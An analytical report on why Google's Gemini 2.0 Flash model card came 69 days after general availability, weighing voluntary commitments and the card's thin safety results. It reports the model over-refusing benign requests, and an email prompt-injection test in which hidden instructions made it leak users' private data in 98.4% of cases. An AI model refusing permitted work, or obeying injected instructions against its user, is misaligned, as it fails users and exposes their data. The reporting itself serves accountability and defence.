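# The Late Model Card for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash

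## What is a model card, and what had Google promised to publish?

Gemini 2.0 Flash is a small, fast general-purpose AI model that Google released as an experimental version in December 2024 and for general use in February 2025. A model card is a short public document that describes a model, how its developer tested it, and its limits and risks. The card for Gemini 2.0 Flash is dated 15 April 2025. Twelve days earlier, the technology news site TechCrunch had reported that the cards for this model and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro were missing. Critics, mostly concerned with Gemini 2.5 Pro, accused Google of breaking promises to governments.

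### Where model cards come from

The model card is largely Google's own invention. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every machine-learning model with a record of one or two pages. Eight of the paper's nine authors gave Google addresses. The proposal was meant for cases like commercial face recognition, which companies were already using when researchers showed that it made far more errors on some groups of people than on others. Someone choosing a model had no way to learn about such faults beforehand.

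The proposed card had nine sections, running from basic details and intended uses through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. Its main part was a table of performance by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together, since a good average can hide bad results for some groups. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" included two examples, for programs that detect smiles in photographs and toxic comments. It did not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, but it did call for the card to be released with the model, since a card is most useful before people decide whether to use the model.

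Google's recent cards keep the name and the rough outline. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is six pages long and covers training data, benchmark results, intended use, and ethics and safety, but it gives no results by demographic group. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a usually longer equivalent called a system card. The newsletter Transformer says system cards generally describe safety tests and their results in detail, and that in early 2025 those results included some worrying evidence of dangerous capabilities. Reporters often use the two names interchangeably, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) do in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, and the difference doesn't affect the promises described below.

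Google also publishes technical reports, each covering a whole family of models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) likens them to academic papers. Under the plan in the Gemini 2.0 Flash card, Google would publish a card for the model, a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", and further reports on dangerous capabilities at "regular cadences", though it did not specify how often. So Google never meant the card alone to hold everything that a rival would put into a system card.

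### When is a model released?

Whether a model card is late depends on what counts as the release, and Google releases its models in stages, starting with an experimental version. In late 2024, Google told developers on its *Experimental models* page that these versions were "not for production use", meaning that developers should not build finished products on them, and that it might swap one for another without notice. Google said it offered them to gather feedback, get new work to developers quickly, and "highlight the pace of innovation". It also said they were "available for all users".

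General availability (GA) is the stage at which Google supports a model for production use. Google Cloud calls such a version stable and defines it in *Model versions and lifecycle* as a "publicly released version" that customers can rely on from its release date. Gemini 2.0 Flash became generally available on 5 February 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* page.

Preview sits between the two, and its meaning has changed. On the 2024 page, Google offered experimental models "in Preview", and its terms ruled out using them in production. By 2026, Google was telling developers they could use preview models in production, typically with billing enabled, tighter traffic limits and at least two weeks' notice before withdrawal. The term matters more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google still called a preview when it published the model's card, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google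 released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

Anybody could use the experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, though a company could argue that a version it may withdraw at any time is not yet a public release. Counting from general availability instead makes the delay shorter, but the model card still came after that date.

### The White House commitments, July 2023

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the sixth, set out in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), they promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations (including those of dangerous capabilities, as far as it can responsibly disclose them), limitations that affect how people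 should use the model, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that this is the only one of the eight commitments under which companies agreed to make such information public. They add that the commitments remained in place after the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The companies had said they intended to keep to them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

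Whether the promise applies to Gemini 2.0 Flash depends on what "within scope" means. Any pledge about particular models covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives the example of models more powerful than any yet released, and names OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan among those released. It does not make clear what date "current" refers to, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is covered on some readings but not others.

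"Current" could mean as of July 2023. Two organizations read the clause roughly that way at the time. CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, wrote that the commitments would not reach systems only as capable as "today's best general-purpose AI system", GPT-4. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), expected them to apply to the next generation of models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released some seventeen months later, very probably exceeds a threshold fixed at GPT-4's capabilities in July 2023. But that threshold would never rise. Within a few years nearly every cheap model would exceed it, and a clause meant to narrow the commitments would hardly narrow them, leaving only the word "significant" to limit which models they cover.

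"Current" could instead mean at the time of each release. This reading better fits the "e.g." in front of the named models, and the critics of 2025 read the clause this way. Nolan and Kahn paraphrase it as covering models beyond the state of the art at the time, and conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly" in scope. Transformer reached the same view by quoting Google's own launch post, which called the model "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". That argument is strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it does not carry over to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google's card compares Flash only with other Google models. Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger model of the previous generation, on ten of the thirteen benchmarks, often narrowly. It loses on the other three, one of them by a wide margin (70.5% against 82.6% on a test of understanding very long inputs). That record makes Flash a good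 upgrade, as Google advertised it, but it is hard to call the model "overall more powerful" than everything else in the industry.

When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the administration changed the threshold. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version they signed, compares a new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Gemini 2.0 Flash might well meet that threshold if Gemini 1.5 Pro counts as Google's most advanced model before it. Wang and colleagues describe the change as a modification of the commitments' scope, and relied partly on it when they chose to score each company by its flagship model. But Google had signed the July text, so it would be a stretch to hold it to a clause in a document that other companies signed.

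OpenAI openly used the narrow reading in April 2025, when it said it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's own reasoning models had beaten it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan observed that OpenAI was at the same time promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety results. Gemini 2.0 Flash was in roughly the same position, better than any model Google had previously documented but below the frontier, and the July 2023 wording, on its more natural reading, does not cover it.

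### The G7 code, October 2023

The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7 governments agreed in October 2023, has a broader scope. It calls for "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases" of advanced AI systems, whether or not a new model outperforms existing ones. The contents it lists closely follow the White House list, with the addition of risks to human rights. The code applies to organizations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that serve many purposes), but doesn't define that phrase.

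Google's own conduct suggests that the promise covered Gemini 2.0 Flash. On 22 April 2025, a week after the card, Google (2025) filed a report on how it applies the code, and gave the phased release of Gemini 2.0 as an example of its caution over deployment. Having cited these models to show that it handles advanced AI carefully, Google would find it hard to deny that they are advanced. Flash was also the first Gemini 2.0 model to appear, according to Vercel's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* page, so "new significant release" describes it well.

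The code creates only a weak obligation. It is, in its own words, "voluntary guidance", and nearly all its provisions use "should". Nolan and Kahn list Google among the companies that committed to comply with it, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, spoke to them about companies' pledges to do so. But Wang and colleagues write that companies have not signed on to the code in the way they signed some national commitments. Google's filing shows that it takes part in the reporting scheme, but not that it signed a promise to follow the code.

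### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

At the summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a further set of commitments. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind" among the companies. Google DeepMind is the division that builds Gemini. Its general counsel, Tom Lue, said in the release that the commitments would help establish "important best practices" among leading developers.

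In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm a list of existing best practices, including public reporting of a model or system's capabilities, limitations, and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". In paragraph VII, they also commit to "provide public transparency" on how they assess and manage severe risks, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. In those cases, they should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home government.

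The Seoul commitments also apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is broader than the White House text, which would leave out a model that only matches the most advanced ones. It is still doubtful that the Seoul commitments cover Gemini 2.0 Flash, because it was the fast, inexpensive model in its family and did not consistently match even Gemini 1.5 Pro.

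The best evidence on the other side is that the card lists, among the tests Google ran before release, evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy for testing models for capabilities that could cause severe harm. The Seoul signatories promised to write this kind of document for models they called frontier. If Google thought Flash worth testing under the framework, paragraph VII would seem to call for some public account of the result. This evidence is not conclusive, since a cautious company may test more models than it has to, and it shouldn't be punished for that by having every extra test treated as an admission that the model is frontier.

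### No deadline

None of the three texts sets a deadline for reports on individual models. The negotiators could evidently set deadlines when they wanted to, since the Seoul signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave Google 76.7%, the third-highest score of the sixteen companies. Seven of the thirty indicators concern public reporting, but none of the thirty concerns timing, because the text contains nothing about it. Wang and colleagues also criticize the commitments for vague wording and for having no mechanism to monitor what companies did.

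The lack of a deadline does not mean that a company can publish whenever convenient. The White House document begins by saying that companies must make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes testing them and "making the results of those assessments public". This appears only in the preamble, not in the numbered commitments, but it shows the intent. The White House and G7 texts both call for the results of tests that establish whether a model is fit to leave development. A company that has run those tests has the results on the day it releases the model, and may need time to write them up, but hardly months. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, speaking to Nolan and Kahn about Gemini 2.5 Pro, made a comparison with cars and planes, which nobody proposes to sell first and check for safety later. Transformer, also discussing Gemini 2.5 Pro,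 pointed out that when companies regulate themselves, outsiders cannot tell without a report whether any testing took place.

On 17 April 2025 a Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan, who were writing about Gemini 2.5 Pro, that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The denial is easier to defend for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The White House text probably did not cover that model, and the Seoul text may not have. The G7 code probably did, but only as guidance, and Google had published a card by the time of the denial. The remaining complaint is that the card was late, but the code sets no time limit. In its filing under the code on 22 April, Google was asked how often it updates such documents and said it published model cards and technical reports "regularly". Asked how they reflect significant new releases, it pointed to its annual report on responsible AI.

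## How late was the card, and how did Google explain it?

Google published the Gemini 2.0 Flash card 69 days after making the model generally available and 125 days after first offering it to the public. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which drew most of the criticism, came 22 days after that model's first release. Google's statements to reporters in April 2025 mostly concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro and do little to explain the longer delay for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

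### The dates

Google dates the experimental release of Gemini 2.0 Flash to 11 December 2024 in its public changelog for the Gemini API, through which developers use its models. That day, Basu Mallick and Korevec (2024) told developers to expect general availability "early next year" in *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* that the experimental model was open to "all Gemini users", who could select it from a menu in Google's chatbot.

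On 30 January 2025, *Try Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Gemini app* (Kane, 2025) announced that the chatbot now used Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google had removed the "experimental" label, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 2.0 Flash is finally ready for prime time* (2025). General availability followed on 5 February, when Google told developers they could "now build production applications with 2.0 Flash". In *Gemini 2.0*, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) advertised higher usage limits and simpler pricing with the release.

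Google also introduced a cheaper model that day, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, as a public preview. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2025) announced its general availability on 25 February in *Start building with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite*.

The card dates come from *Model cards*, a list on Google DeepMind's website. The list dates the Gemini 2.0 Flash card 15 April 2025, as does the card itself. The Flash-Lite date is marked "Updated 10 April 2025", which could refer to first publication or a revision, because Google DeepMind puts "updated" before every date on the list. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the date is the day Google gives for the card's publication, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro it is in late June, more than two months after Google first published that card. An earlier Flash-Lite card may therefore have existed, so the first one appeared at most 44 days after the model's general availability.

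| Model | Stage | Date | Days until the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Experimental release | 11 December 2024 | 125 |
| | In use in the Gemini app | 30 January 2025 | 75 |
| | General availability | 5 February 2025 | 69 |
| | Model card | 15 April 2025 | |
| | Shutdown | 1 June 2026 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Public preview | 5 February 2025 | 64 at most |
| | General availability | 25 February 2025 | 44 at most |
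| | Model card, as listed | 10 April 2025 | |
| | Shutdown | 1 June 2026 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental release | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| | Paid preview | 4 April 2025 | 12 |
| | Model card | 16 April 2025 | |
| | General availability | 17 June 2025 | Card came 62 days earlier |

Google shut down both Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June 2026, the date also given in Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite*. Gemini 2.0 Flash had been generally available for 481 days, and it had no card for about the first seventh of that time. Those first weeks probably matter more than their share of the total, because many developers decide then whether to build on a new model. On 25 February, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick presented two companies that used Gemini 2.0 Flash in their products: Dawn, which monitors other firms' AI systems, and Mosaic, which edits video. Both had chosen the model at least seven weeks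 before its card was available.

### Which date to count from

If a model card is for the people who use the model, the delay should be counted from 11 December, when Google was offering the experimental version to users around the world. Pichai also wrote that Google had begun limited tests of Gemini 2.0 in AI Overviews, the search-result summaries that then reached a billion people.

However, the December model was not quite the model that the card describes. Google described the version it put into the app in January and made generally available in February as "updated", and the card gives that version's benchmark results under the heading "GA". If Google had published a card in December, it would have had to revise it within eight weeks. That would have taken some work, but not much for a six-page document, and Google later did the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it replaced the first public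 version of that model in May 2025, it revised the card, and a footnote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* distinguishes the two versions.

Counting from 5 February avoids this dispute, because by then Google had dropped the experimental label, was selling the model for production use, and had settled on the version that the card covers. That gives a delay of 69 days, the figure that is hardest for Google to contest. For people who use only the chatbot, 30 January is the more natural starting date, but it adds only six days.

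The starting point matters much more for the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the Gemini 2.0 Flash card was later by either measure. Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 22 days after the model's experimental release, compared with 125 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the Gemini 2.5 Pro card came out two months before the stable version, though the model had changed by then. If only general availability counts, Google can be criticized for the late Gemini 2.0 Flash card but not for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Most critics in April 2025 did the reverse, objecting to the delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro and not the one for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

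Google also chooses the labels, and it did not use them consistently. Its log lists the December version of Gemini 2.0 Flash as an "Experimental" model released "for public preview". Google titled the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), then in the May revision renamed the same version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". If a company has to document a model only after it leaves the experimental stage, the company decides when that requirement takes effect.

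### The reporting of March and April 2025

Transformer made the first of the main complaints, within days of the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and by many accounts Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than those models. Without a card, nobody outside Google could tell whether it posed the same risk. Transformer also cited a Wired article about Google rushing its product testing, which reported that several reviewers had quit over concerns they felt Google had not fully addressed, but added that Google had since created new roles in its trust and safety teams. Transformer did not mention Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been generally available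 for about seven weeks without a card.

In this coverage, only TechCrunch's article of 3 April named Gemini 2.0 Flash as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came out 57 days after Gemini 2.0 Flash became generally available.

Fortune's article of 9 April covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had submitted the model to the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart for testing. Google did not answer, although it had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini. The companies had promised at Seoul to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks, so Nolan and Kahn counted the silence as a further possible breach. Sandra Wachter of Oxford told them that safety standards were falling across the industry under the pressure to be first. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, said that if companies kept falling short of their own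 promises, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies could not shirk.

Within a week of that article, Google had all three cards on its website. Criticism still focused on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was now about the card's lack of detail rather than its lateness. Kahn and Nolan reported on 17 April that Bankston had called the model's documentation "meager". The next day, Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reported that the missing details made the model's risks difficult to assess. A second TechCrunch article made the same criticism and included comments from Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the think tank IAPS, according to IAPS's *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say*. The Gemini 2.0 Flash card had come out a day before the 2.5 Pro card and was also six pages long, but these articles were not about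 it.

The timing suggests that the reporting at least sped up publication. Google published the Gemini 2.0 Flash card twelve days after an article pointed out that the model still had none eight weeks after general availability. But on 2 April, the day before that article, Google had already told Fortune that model cards were "forthcoming", so it may have been preparing all three as a batch regardless of the press.

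The critics had good reason to focus on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it was the stronger model, Google's promises applied to it more clearly, and the worry about biological weapons was more serious for a frontier model. A three-week gap for such a model may well matter more than a ten-week gap for a cheap one. Still, Google had put Gemini 2.0 Flash into its own chatbot, and most of the coverage overlooked that model's longer delay.

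Other companies were also publishing late or thin documents that spring. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card, according to Nolan and Kahn. OpenAI gave Transformer some information about its safety testing on request, whereas Google DeepMind had not replied about Gemini 2.5 Pro by the time Transformer published. Kahn and Nolan judged Meta's Llama 4 model card to be about as long and detailed as the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, and safety experts criticized it too.

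### Google's replies

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google staff outside the development team carry out the assurance evaluations to inform the release decision. The spokesperson also promised a report with more safety information. On 17 April, Google denied that it had gone back on its commitments and said that a technical report would follow once the final version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro family was fully available. In the new card, Google added that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

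If Google's statement about testing is true, it did not release an untested model, but the complaint that outsiders could not see the results still stands. If anything, the complaint is stronger, because a company that has finished its tests has less reason to delay publishing the results.

Google had given similar assurances about Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the December announcement, it described "performing extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations" as it developed its new models. In February, it described a training method in which Gemini criticizes its own responses. It also described using automated attacks to find weaknesses, including indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system is likely to retrieve. This was more than Google offered at the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither announcement included any safety test results,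 and the February one did not mention a model card.

Google could also say that an experimental model is a trial, and that it doesn't have to publish a card until the trial is over. Google DeepMind appears to follow a rule like this. Its list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released "as an experimental model only". The rule makes some sense, because Google logged at least eight experimental Gemini models between mid-November 2024 and late March 2025, some of them a week apart. Writing a full card for each would have been a lot of work, and the cards would soon have been out of date.

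Under this rule, however, Gemini 2.0 Pro never got a card. Google introduced it on 5 February 2025 as its best model yet for coding and complex prompts, offered it to subscribers of the Gemini app's Advanced tier, and scheduled its shutdown for that December. The defence is weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro as well, because Google offered a paid version from 4 April, and Kahn and Nolan reported that it was making the model widely available to American college students.

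For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence stops applying on 5 February at the latest, so it could excuse only the first 56 of the 125 days. Google gave no other explanation for the remaining 69 in its statements to Fortune or in the card.

Lack of time is not a convincing explanation for the delay. Google said in the December announcement that general availability would follow in January, so its staff knew they would soon need documentation for a finished model. Much of the material also existed by February. On 5 February Google published a table comparing its models on the same range of abilities as the table in the card. In the card, Google still labels Flash-Lite a "Public Preview", a status that ended on 25 February, most likely because it reused a table from early that month. Google also states in the card that it ran its safety evaluations before release. It still had to write up the safety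 results and get the document approved, but ten weeks is a long time for that, and it looks as though nobody at Google treated the card as urgent.

### Unfinished tests or a policy of waiting?

Kahn and Nolan reported two explanations from Bankston for the late and thin card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card lacked key results, such as those of attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for biological weapons. This suggested to Bankston that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests and was still working on them in mid-April. The other possibility he gave was that Google had finished the tests but had a new policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all its users.

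Google's statement of 2 April is only partial evidence against the idea that the card was late because testing was unfinished. The statement covers development and assurance evaluations but does not mention tests for dangerous capabilities. A model can pass a check against Google's content policies while specialists are still assessing how much it would help someone build a weapon.

There is better evidence for a policy of waiting. In the card, Google said it would publish its technical report after the whole 2.5 series became generally available. Google also promised one full report "once per model family", and Bankston worried that it might then publish no separate results for versions adapted to, say, coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. But a policy of waiting explains only why the card had so little in it, not why it was three weeks late. Google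 published the card while the model was still a preview, so it cannot have been waiting for general availability.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is another reason for doubt. Google had made the model available to all users of its app by the end of January 2025. If the policy had been in force, the results should have come out then, but they didn't come out until mid-April. Google may have adopted the policy later, which would be consistent with Bankston's suggestion that it was new.

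If Google disclosed when it began and finished each test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on which version, outsiders could see whether the dangerous-capability tests were complete by 25 March. Undated results in a later technical report would not be enough, because Google could have run the tests in March and withheld the results, or run them in May on a newer version. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, the internal body that decides on releases, would also have records of which results it had when it approved the model. An outside tester such as the AI Security Institute could say when it received the model, if Google submitted it at all.

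## What did the card say about safety, and what came out only later?

The safety section of the Gemini 2.0 Flash card takes up about two of its six pages. It gives five test results, none of which shows how often the model breaks Google's content policies. A June 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models added more figures, including a 98.4% success rate for an email attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither document reports whether Gemini 2.0 Flash reached any of Google's thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

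### Tests, safeguards and admitted faults

The card lists five kinds of testing that Google did before release. Google ran automated tests during and after training. Specialist teams did red teaming (adversarial testing), and Google automated some of that work to test more widely. It also ran assurance evaluations and tests under its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF).

Google includes its Responsibility and Safety Council in the same list, although the council is a committee rather than a test. The council reviewed early assessments of the model's new capabilities and gave the developers feedback. It later reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions. The card does not give the standard the council applied or any conditions it set, so readers can't tell why the council approved the model.

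The card gives each safeguard one line and no evidence of how much it helped. Google filtered the training data and used conditional pre-training, which usually means labelling training text (by toxicity, for example) so that the model learns to tell the kinds apart. It then trained the model further on example answers and on feedback from humans and a "critic". Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report published in June, describes the critic as another model that grades answers against written criteria. Google's products can also add filters.

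Google names two main safety limitations, over-refusal and tone. The model sometimes declines requests that the policies allow, such as "Do I sound Italian?", and its refusals can come across as "preachy". Both are faults of too much caution, which are fairly easy for a company to admit. The card also has evidence of too little caution, since violations increase when the prompt includes an image, but Google reports this only in the results, not as a limitation.

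### Five results without a base rate

Google compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro numbered 002. All five results come from automated tests.

| Test | Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −1.0% | Fewer violations |
| Multilingual safety | −1.0% | Fewer violations |
| Image-to-text safety | +1.5% | More violations |
| Tone of refusals | +1.5% | Better tone |
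| Following instructions while staying safe | No change | |

Google describes these as "absolute" changes, which should mean percentage points. The table is easy to misread because +1.5% is an improvement for tone but a regression for images. Google's later cards marked improvements and regressions in different colours.

The bigger problem is that a change in percentage points means little without the starting rate. Google would report "+1.5%" whether the violation rate on prompts with images rose from 2% to 3.5% or from 40% to 41.5%. In the first case, the new model would break the policies 75% more often than the old one. In the second, it would break them only about 4% more often, but both models would fail too often to be usable for such prompts.

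Google also leaves out the number of prompts and any margin of error. With 1,000 prompts, a one-point difference could well be chance even at the lower of those two rates, so the two improvements in the table may not be real. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* still reports changes against an earlier model.

The image result is probably real, because the assurance evaluations also found worse results on images. Google withholds the prompts for those tests from the model's developers so that they can't train the model to pass them. The Gemini 2.0 models had lower violation rates than Gemini 1.5 Pro for most types of input, but there was "a small regression" on image-to-text. Google says the overall rates "remained low" but gives no figure. If rates were also low in the automated test, the invented case above with the 75% increase is closer to the real one.

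### What the card left out

The card refers to Google's content policies without listing them, so a reader can't tell what counts as a violation. Google listed them in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, at least by the May revision. They cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content such as instructions for causing real-world harm, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. A rise in violations would be much more worrying in some categories than in others, but Google gives only a combined figure for each test.

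Google mentions human and automated red teaming but gives no results from it, or from the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) tests. The G7 code, which probably covered this model, asks for both.

The card doesn't mention outside safety testers because Google hadn't used any on its Flash models, as it disclosed in the June report. Google reserves external testing for its most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, and had done it for Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That's a defensible use of a limited budget. But Flash was the model Google put in front of the most people, and they could have learned from one sentence in the card that every safety result came from Google itself.

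Some of the card was also out of date by April. It still labeled Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite "Public Preview", and one coding test in the benchmark table uses questions dated up to 1 February, which fits a table compiled in February. This isn't proof, since somebody may have forgotten to change the label, and it doesn't show when the safety results were produced.

### What the June technical report added

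Google promised a detailed technical report in the Gemini 2.0 Flash card and published it nine weeks later, on 17 June 2025. The report covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two older Gemini 2.0 models, so readers have to know to look for it under Gemini 2.5. It compares both Gemini 2.0 models with Gemini 1.5 Flash 002, the smaller model of the previous generation.

| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
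|---|---|---|
| Violations, English text | −12.7% | −14.3% |
| Violations, multilingual text | −7.8% | −7.3% |
| Violations, image-to-text | +5.2% | +4.6% |
| Tone | +1.5% | +8.4% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −13.2% | −19.7% |

Flash-Lite has its own card, and the Flash card includes it only in the benchmark table, where it scores below Flash on all thirteen tests. The June figures compare both models with the same older model. Flash-Lite broke the policies on English text a little less often than Flash, but it lost more helpfulness. Both models look safer partly because they refused more. Google more or less agrees. It called the 2.0 models "substantially safer" than their predecessors but said they "over-refused on a wide variety of benign user requests". In April it had written only that Gemini 2.0 Flash would "sometimes" refuse.

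In the card, Google recommends Gemini 2.0 Flash as an upgrade for people who use Gemini 1.5 Flash. It includes 1.5 Flash in the benchmark table but not in the safety table. A developer moving from 1.5 Flash would have read in April that instruction following was unchanged, which was true only in comparison with 1.5 Pro. Google later reported a drop of 13.2% compared with 1.5 Flash.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's text figures of −1.0% in April and −12.7% in June aren't comparable, so they don't show that the model became much safer. The June figure uses a different model as its baseline, and Google had revised both text tests to cover more risks. Google warns that the revised tests' results aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure changed substantially even against the same baseline, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. Google reported 8.6% fewer text violations than the baseline in the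 May revision of that model's card, but only 0.9% fewer in June. Google had also updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in between, so the revised test may not account for all of the change.

The warning about revised tests does not cover the image test. The April and June image figures still have different baselines, but both show Gemini 2.0 Flash doing worse than an older model. Google notes in June that it found no "egregious" failures in the image results.

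The June report also gives the first actual rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In automated red teaming, where other AI models search for prompts that make the target fail, Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the policy on dangerous content 25.2% of the time, compared with 38.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ordinary users would see far fewer failures because they aren't looking for them. The same exercise found unhelpful answers 8.1% of the time, slightly less than the 9.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This seems inconsistent with the 13.2% drop in the table above, but the two tests presumably measure different kinds of unhelpfulness.

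The worst result came from a test of whether an outsider could hide instructions in an email that made the model send them the user's private information when the user asked for a summary. The most effective attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash in 98.4% of 500 scenarios, 16.2 percentage points more than against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two other attacks were less effective than they had been against 1.5 Flash, at 68.0% and 67.2%, but a real attacker would use the most effective one. The most effective attack against Flash-Lite succeeded 75.4% of the time, and Google attributed the lower rate mostly to the model being less capable. Google trained the Gemini 2.5 models specifically to resist such attacks, and the highest success rate fell to 53.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

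Developers could have used this information more than anything else missing from the April card. Google promoted Gemini 2.0 Flash in the card for "agentic experiences", meaning products in which the model acts for the user, such as by reading email, but the card doesn't mention the risk. Google doesn't date the test, so it may not have had the 98.4% figure in April, but it had told developers in February that it was using automated attacks of this kind.

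The report also briefly covers bias, which model cards were originally meant to document. Google found that its Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models made fewer unfounded guesses about people in photographs than Gemini 1.5 did. They still tended to make more of these guesses about people with lighter skin, and they refused more often when the photograph showed someone with darker skin. Google gives no numbers and doesn't report results for Gemini 2.0 Flash separately.

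### Dangerous capabilities

The FSF sets critical capability levels (CCLs), thresholds above which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. The CCLs cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and models that deceive the people overseeing them. Google also sets lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below these, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of testing won't reach the CCLs.

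Google's published verdicts are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached none of the CCLs but did reach an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. That model's card describes the results as "contrasting with 2.0 Pro and previous versions", and Google again used Gemini 2.0 Pro for comparison in June. The Gemini 2.0 model in these comparisons is therefore the experimental one that never got a card, and Google gives no verdict on Gemini 2.0 Flash in either document.

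Google writes in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card that its evaluations of "Gemini 2.0" had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the CCLs. By Google's logic, this implies that the Gemini 2.0 models it tested had stayed below the alert thresholds, though the card doesn't name those models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also much more capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash (84.0% against 60.1% on a test of graduate-level science questions), so if Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no CCL, Gemini 2.0 Flash almost certainly didn't either. Google makes this argument explicitly for Gemini 2.5 Flash in its *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), relying on the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could have added a similar sentence to the Gemini 2.0 Flash card, but the argument would have had to rest on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose results it had not put in a card.

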